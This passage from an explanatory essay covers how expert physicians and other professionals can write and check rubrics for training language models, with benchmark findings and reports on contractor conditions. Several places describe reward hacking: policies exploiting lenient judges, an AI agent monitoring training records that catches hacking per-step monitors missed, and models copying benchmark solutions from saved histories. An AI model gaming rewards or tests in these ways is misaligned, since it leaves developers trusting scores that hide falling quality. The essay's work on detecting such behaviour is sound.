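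However, a different variant of GRPO scored 13.3 without any of these changes, and each result comes from a single training run. A new model trained on the final rubric scored only 9.0, barely above the untrained model's 8.8. The benefit may therefore depend on revising the rubric as the policy changes, so having an expert fix the wording once may not be enough.

There is little good evidence that adding prohibitions improves rubrics that mostly list things to include. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest it only as a next step. In experiments by Li and colleagues and by Gunjal and colleagues, penalties either lowered scores or made no difference. A few prohibitions from an expert might still work better, but before training begins, she should check how accurately the judge applies them.

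An expert reviewing held-out cases needs to work without the rubric some of the time. If our physician marks late drafts against her own criteria, she can catch the judge's errors but may miss what the criteria omit. She could instead compare 20 pairs of summaries, one from the trained model and one from an earlier version, without knowing which is which. If she preferred the earlier version as often as the panel preferred the untrained model, she would choose it about 16 times out of 20. If the two versions were equally good, the chance of her choosing the earlier one at least 16 times would be only 0.6%. At 20 minutes a pair, the test would take her less than seven hours. None of these experiments tested such a review with human experts, though Ye and Benton's checks with an AI expert support the general idea.

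Stopping earlier preserves gains that further training would destroy, but the developer has to know when to stop. The training judge's marks won't help, because they keep rising. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that needs no judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in view, and the developer calculates how probable it would find the same answers without the rubric:

gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it

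The gap is normally negative and moves towards zero as the policy learns to write such answers unprompted. When it stops closing, training is probably no longer helping. In the medical runs, the model still had a lot to learn. Before training, the panel gave it 75% when it could see the rubric and 25% when it could not, and training with the weak judge never raised its score without the rubric above 38%.

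In every run, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. Across three model sizes, stopping where the gap was smallest lost at most 0.13% of the best score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the weak judge's highest score. But the gap tracks how well the policy has learned the rubric, so it can't be used to detect that the rubric is incomplete.

Developers can also look for reward hacking in the training records. Wang and colleagues gave an AI agent the prompts, rubrics, answers and scores from their six affected runs, without revealing the planted features. The agent detected reward hacking in all six, and its estimates of when the hacking began were within 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six, because a phrase that looks harmless in one answer becomes suspicious only when it starts appearing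 in most of them. A developer could use such an agent to choose which drafts to show the expert, who can then decide whether the change is an improvement.

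## How should expert data collection be organised?

Checks on late drafts can catch reward hacking, but by then the developer has already paid for the tasks, the rubrics and the training run. Catching mistakes earlier is cheaper. The table gives a possible order of work, and its last column divides 200 hours from four physicians who are preparing 60 discharge-summary tasks.

| Step | What happens | What it prevents | Hours |
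|---|---|---|---|
| Choose tasks | Physicians pick varied cases, and the developer tries them on a current model. | Practice on cases that are too easy or unlike real work | 5 |
| Select experts | Each applicant judges a few drafts as a trial. | Confident marks from people who can't judge this work | 4 |
| Calibrate | All four mark the same drafts and discuss the differences. | Hidden differences in standards | 12 |
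| Draft | One physician writes each rubric, perhaps starting from a model's draft. | Rewards that miss what good work requires | 60 |
| Review | A second physician checks each rubric independently. | One person's slips and habits becoming the standard | 30 |
| Check that the task is solvable | A third physician confirms that the record contains what the rubric demands. | Penalties for leaving out information the model never had | 20 |
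| Test the judge | Two physicians and the judge mark the same 100 drafts. | Training on a judge that misapplies the rubric | 33 |
| Train | The developer saves copies of the model at intervals. | Losing a good version by training for too long | 0 |
| Return failures | Physicians read new drafts during and after training. | Falling quality that the reward hides | 36 |

Writing rubrics takes less than a third of the time in this plan. If the physicians spent all 200 hours on it, they could write 200 rubrics instead of 60, but nobody would know which rubrics were wrong or whether the judge could apply them. The 36 hours at the end are enough to read 216 drafts at ten minutes each. The division of hours is an illustration. Experiments support several of the steps but have not tested the whole sequence.

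When a physician finds a bad draft with a high reward, she should note the cause. If the judge misread a criterion, the developer needs to reword it or change the judge. If the rubric lacks a criterion, she can write one. If the record is missing a page, the task has to come out of training until someone repairs it.

### Choosing tasks and experts

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) documents most of the steps that come before training. The researchers, at the data company Scale AI, had 182 professionals write 1,100 finance and law tasks with 19,356 criteria, or about six tasks per person and 18 criteria per task.

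The researchers asked for questions the professionals would ask themselves or had heard from clients, and discouraged exam-style questions. Exam questions are easier to write, but they usually supply every relevant fact, which clients often don't.

Experts can misjudge how hard a task will be for a model. The Swedish business site Dagens PS describes a mathematician, Bogdan Grechuk, who writes problems for Surge AI that he is convinced no model will solve within two years. The latest ChatGPT then solves them in half an hour. A developer should therefore run a current model several times on each task before paying for a rubric, and set aside tasks where every attempt is excellent or every attempt is hopeless.

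Choosing only tasks that the model fails could also make the cases unrepresentative. The model may fail on a patient with five rare diseases, but few patients on the ward are like that. The 60 cases should include some ordinary ones on which the model does well only some of the time.

Every legal contributor to *PRBench* had a law degree, and finance contributors needed a master's degree, a professional qualification or at least six years' experience. They also had to pass a test, and they wrote only about topics they knew. A test is useful because a good doctor may still be bad at explaining what is wrong with a draft. Our developer could give applicants a summary with a planted error and see who finds and clearly describes it.

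An expert's knowledge can also be too local. Gold reports that Mercor hired comedians from the Harvard Lampoon, a student humour magazine, to write jokes and rubrics for a model. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, said the project really needed people who understood how humour varies from place to place.

Experts should calibrate their grading with each other before anyone writes a rubric. If one physician fails every summary that omits the kidney test and another never looks for it, they can agree on a standard at the start instead of discovering the difference after 60 rubrics are finished.

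### Drafting, review and the test of the judge

In *PRBench*, the experts who wrote each task also wrote 10 to 30 criteria for it, with weights from −10 to +10. To set each weight, they first chose one of six levels of importance, such as "critically important", and then a number within that level's range. This should make the weights more consistent than choosing a number directly.

A second expert edited each task and sent feedback to its author. An automatic check looked for criteria that broke the writing rules, and reviewers read a random sample by hand. Finally, experts who had not written the task said whether they agreed that each criterion was accurate, relevant and well constructed, and gave a short reason. They agreed with 93.9% of the criteria.

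At that rate, a rubric of average length still contains about one criterion that another expert would reject. If the rejected criteria were spread at random, about two-thirds of the rubrics would have at least one.

Some awkward criteria also passed the checks. Under the rules, a criterion should cover only one point, but a published example about a bank's cash reserves gives 10 points for naming all four steps to take after a warning. A lenient judge could award the full 10 for naming only three, which is the mistake that Mahmoud and colleagues found most often.

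Akyürek and colleagues also had pairs of experts and three possible judge models mark answers to 101 tasks:

| Marks compared with an expert's | Kappa | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Another expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |

Two of the models agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, and the researchers chose o4-mini because it was the cheaper of the two. A developer who skipped this test might have picked Claude Haiku 4.5, the newest of the three, and ended up with a less accurate judge.

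GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the answers, and neither had been trained against these judges, so our physicians would still need to repeat the test on their own policy's drafts during training. Akyürek and colleagues used their tasks only to evaluate models, and kept some private to check whether later models had been trained on the public ones. Our developer should also keep perhaps ten of the 60 cases out of training, to check whether the model has improved on patients it wasn't trained on.

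### Faults that survive review

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having software developers remove faulty tasks from an older coding benchmark. It stopped recommending the benchmark in February 2026, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. Its researchers had re-examined 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of the 138 had tests that rejected correct solutions. So at least 16% of the whole set, or about 82 tasks, was faulty.

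OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken too. According to the news site NeuronFeed, the estimate covers the 731 public tasks, so roughly 220 are broken.

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* traces the faults to the use of tasks from real software projects, which can be too strict, too vague or misleading when a model attempts them. It also reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' saved histories. Discharge-summary tasks could have similar faults:

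| Fault | In a coding task | In a discharge-summary task |
|---|---|---|
| Too strict | The tests accept only one way of writing the code. | The rubric requires a drug's brand name when its generic name is just as clear. |
| Too vague | The tests require something that the request doesn't mention and the files don't imply. | The rubric requires a follow-up date that appears nowhere in the record. |
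| Misleading | The request points towards a solution that the tests reject. | The request says to continue all the patient's medicines, but the rubric penalises continuing the aspirin. |
| Answer left in the files | The project's history contains the solution. | The patient's folder contains the signed summary. |

Even problems with definite answers can be faulty. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that experts wrote for the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) records that a new version in June corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, which together make up 42% of the set. Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology site, reports that Epoch found the errors through a systematic review with help from AI.

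A broken task usually just lowers scores in an evaluation, but in training it can reinforce a mistake. Suppose a problem has the wrong reference answer. Of 16 attempts, 12 reach the correct answer, three reach other wrong answers, and one happens to match the reference. The matching attempt gets a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, so the average is 0.06. Training then strongly reinforces the matching attempt, which has an advantage (reward minus average) of +0.94, and slightly discourages all 12 correct ones.

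Tasks that a strong model never passes are a good place to look for faults. Suppose 30 of 100 tasks reject every correct solution, and the model also fails every attempt at seven of the sound tasks. An expert who reviews those 37 tasks will see all 30 faulty ones without reading the other 63. But this review won't find tasks that accept bad work, so she should also read some attempts that passed.

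The most thorough check is to have a second expert do the task with only the files the model will have. If this costs too much, as it may for a task that takes 14 hours, she could instead go through the rubric and, for each criterion, identify the file or ordinary professional knowledge that would lead a good practitioner to meet it. If our physician learned at the bedside that the patient's daughter manages his medicines, a draft can't earn credit for mentioning this unless someone wrote it in the record.

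A solvable task can still leave the model to discover the problem for itself, as the fund task did.

### What experts find difficult

A sensible plan can fail if the experts find the work confusing or exhausting. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) is a 12-week study of how a three-person team at an American university built a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. The experts included the university's teaching consultants.

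The team first wanted to record real consultations. But lecturers sometimes discuss problems that could harm their careers, and recording might have discouraged them from speaking openly or coming at all. The team then staged a few conversations, but these needed too much editing. Finally, it built a simulated lecturer that asked questions by text. Eighteen paid experts replied in their own time and produced more than 130 conversations.

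Conversations with a simulated lecturer were easier to organise, but the experts found them repetitive. One expert could manage only two or three at a time because the lecturer kept raising similar problems, and thought speaking would be less tiring than typing. Experts also said that short written replies did not fully convey their reasoning about teaching.

The 130 conversations were too few for training, so the team had a model generate 1,000 more in the same style. The team did not have time to check these before training on them. If the experts' replies left out some of their reasoning, the generated conversations probably did too.

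The experts also had trouble writing criteria. In three 90-minute workshops, each with two experts, they reviewed criteria that an AI judge would apply to the chatbot. Some kept judging the chatbot itself instead. One expert wanted to see the criteria beforehand, and another wanted to edit the wording and immediately see how the judge's scores changed. The team could not show this during the workshops, and the experts made only minor edits. With a tool that rescores a few saved drafts after every edit, our physician could see at once whether her new wording works.

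The team asked experts to mark whole conversations against the criteria, but the work was so tedious that the developers took it over. They then adjusted the judge until it agreed better with both the experts' marks and their own. The more of their own marks they used, the less the test measured agreement with experts.

Curiosity about AI, available time, pay and trust in the university all encouraged experts to take part. They said they would have been less comfortable helping a commercial project. One described giving "all my tips and tricks" to the simulator despite seeing it as a threat to their job. Szymanski and colleagues recommend telling experts exactly how a project will use their contributions, agreeing on limits to later use, and letting them review the system as it changes.

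The study covered one team at one university, and its lead author worked alongside the developers. It shows what experts disliked but does not measure whether tired or uneasy experts produced worse data.

### What survey research adds

Survey researchers have studied for decades how questions affect people's answers. In *The Science of Data Collection*, Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) argue that people who label training data are in a similar position to survey respondents. Much of the paper's evidence comes from surveys of the public, so the effects on doctors and lawyers may be smaller or different.

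The order in which experts see items can affect their ratings. A very hateful post can make the next one seem milder, and a terrible discharge summary could make a mediocre one after it look good. This would directly distort the advantages used in training. The developer should shuffle the drafts separately for each physician so that no draft always follows the worst one.

Wording and layout also affect the answers people give. People who choose from a list tend to pick the first reasonable options and ignore the rest, so separate yes-or-no questions usually work better. Eckman and colleagues cite an experiment in which asking for two labels on separate screens, rather than on the same screen, produced better models. However, some people tend to say yes to any yes-or-no question.

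This tendency could affect reviews like the one in *PRBench*, where experts said whether they agreed with existing criteria. Asking for written reasons probably helped, but the 93.9% agreement rate may still be too high. The developer can test reviewers by planting faulty criteria. If reviewers catch 14 of 20 (70%) and reject 6.1% of the real criteria, the share of real criteria that are faulty is probably closer to 6.1/0.7 = 8.7%, assuming they rejected no good ones.

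People who see a suggested answer also tend to leave its errors uncorrected, and examples can narrow what they think about. A physician who reviews a finished rubric may therefore miss what it omits. She could write down the three things she considers most important before she opens it. Calibration examples should include rare but serious errors as well as common ones, because people who see only common examples are more likely to overlook rare cases.

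Respondents are more likely to take shortcuts as a survey gets longer, and many don't read the instructions. Eckman and colleagues suggest testing the questions on a few people first, limiting how many items each person labels, and recording how long each answer takes. In surveys, people who answered too fast to have read the question slowed down when warned, and the warnings didn't make them quit. For long professional tasks, a strict limit on items could waste effort because each expert has to learn the files first. Regular breaks and varied cases may be better.

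Relying too heavily on one expert is another risk, because everyone is slightly stricter or more lenient than average. If these differences are independent and have the same typical size, then:

typical error of the combined standard = typical error of one expert × √(sum of each expert's squared share of the work)

Suppose the typical physician's scores are six points too high or too low. If four physicians share the marking equally, the error falls to 6 × √(4 × 0.25²) = 3 points. If one does 70% of the marking and the others do 10% each, it falls only to 4.3 points.

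If one physician scores every draft in a group, subtracting the group's average score removes the effect of her strictness. The developer should therefore assign each group to one physician, and divide the groups evenly among the physicians if the scores will also train a judge.

### Pay and working conditions

Most of the experts who train leading models are contractors. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. According to Dagens PS, Mercor advertises $110 to $250 an hour for doctors and $60 to $150 for lawyers, and states that its average is $111. Mercor's summary of salary data puts the average for AI trainers across the industry at $31.

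These figures imply that the average Mercor contractor works about eight hours a week. At that pace, a 14-hour task takes nearly two weeks, and the expert may forget details of the files between sessions. Part-time work also lets experts keep practising, so they know the current standards of their field. El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei* describes a hospital paediatrician who works 50 to 60 hours a week and trains models for about ten more hours on her days off. She may be tired, but she may also notice a new guideline sooner than someone who has left medicine.

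High pay should attract better experts, though none of these reports measures the quality of their data. How experts are paid probably matters too, because hourly pay gives them a reason to work slowly and pay per task gives them a reason to rush.

According to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, applicants to Mercor first speak to an AI interviewer, and a small percentage also have to share their screens to show their work. An interview can show that a lawyer talks well about contracts, but a trial review of a model's draft tests more directly whether she can find the fault in it.

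Companies often divide the work among people who never see the whole task. El Cronista describes a school social worker, Tasha Kozak, whose team of 40 writes tasks based on fictional cases. A second team reviews the model's responses, and a third fills in further information. Specialised teams can work faster, and separate reviewers are more independent. But task writers who never see the model's responses can't learn which of their criteria fail unless someone sends them the results.

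Contractors may also not know what their work is for. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026), a Chinese version of a report by The Verge and New York Magazine, describes a writer given the pseudonym Katya. Mercor had her write questions, ideal answers and detailed criteria for an unnamed client, without explaining the purpose. An expert in that position has to guess at some standards. For example, a warning that suits a public chatbot may only annoy a doctor. The developer can keep the client's name secret and still tell the expert who will use the model.

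Two days after Katya started, the project paused, and the company soon cancelled it. Her next offer arrived on a Sunday evening, with an introductory meeting 45 minutes after she signed the contract. She was afraid that this job would also vanish, so she worked until she had to sleep. In *I Work in Hollywood*, a television worker describes a project that was meant to last two months at 20 hours a week but ended without notice after two weeks at about ten hours a week. The companies, however, stress flexibility, and Mercor says its contractors choose when and how much to work.

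The survey findings on fatigue suggest that long, hurried sessions lower quality, but the reports don't test this. The harm from ending the work suddenly is more predictable, because the developer can no longer easily ask the physician who wrote a criterion what it meant or have her look at late drafts. A developer who expects to need the physicians again after training should reserve and pay for those hours at the start.

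A Mercor spokeswoman told the reporters that some contractors had been caught using AI to critique AI, and that the company's time-tracking software is meant to prevent this. If a contractor secretly has a model write the rubrics, the developer pays an expert's rate for criteria that may miss what only an expert would notice. The test of the judge could also become misleading, because an expert who copies marks from the same model that serves as the judge will appear to agree with it very closely.

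Monitoring may deter experts from using AI without disclosing it, but it can't show whether someone thought carefully about a case. It may also drive away experts who have other work options, though this is conjecture. Moneywise's *‘Workers are treated like cattle’* reports complaints from contractors about intrusive surveillance. A developer could instead allow AI help and ask experts to mark what the model wrote, so reviewers know which criteria to check most carefully.

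Confidentiality limits what experts can bring from their regular jobs. Foody has said that AI developers hire former employees of firms such as Goldman Sachs partly because those firms don't want to hand over data that could help automate their business. A former banker can generally teach a model how to value a company, but her old spreadsheets usually belong to the bank and may contain clients' secrets. Physicians' notes likewise contain patients' details.

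Fictional cases like Kozak's avoid this problem, but they may be tidier than real ones. Experts can add realistic gaps and contradictions, like those in Corecraft. The developer should tell contractors not to upload documents from past employers, and have reviewers look for real names and figures. If confidential material gets into a training set, the developer may have to discard every task based on it.

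Many contractors know they may be training their own replacements. Katie Williams, a video editor who captions and rates clips for Mercor, told the reporters, "I joked with my friends I'm training AI to take my job someday." Alice Chiao, the emergency physician in Gold's report, sees her work as making AI safe and useful enough to give doctors more time with patients. Foody expects that within ten years people in most jobs will spend much of their time training AI agents, a view that suits his company's business.

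An expert who fears for her job might hold back her most valuable knowledge, but these accounts contain no evidence that anyone has. Withholding would be hard to detect because the rubric would still look complete. A second expert could help find the gaps by independently listing what matters.

Developers could test several of these conjectures cheaply. They could randomly assign contractors to different session lengths, or tell only half of them what the model is for, and plant the same errors in everyone's work. If contractors who know the purpose find more of the errors or write criteria that reviewers correct less often, explaining the purpose would be a cheap way to get better data.
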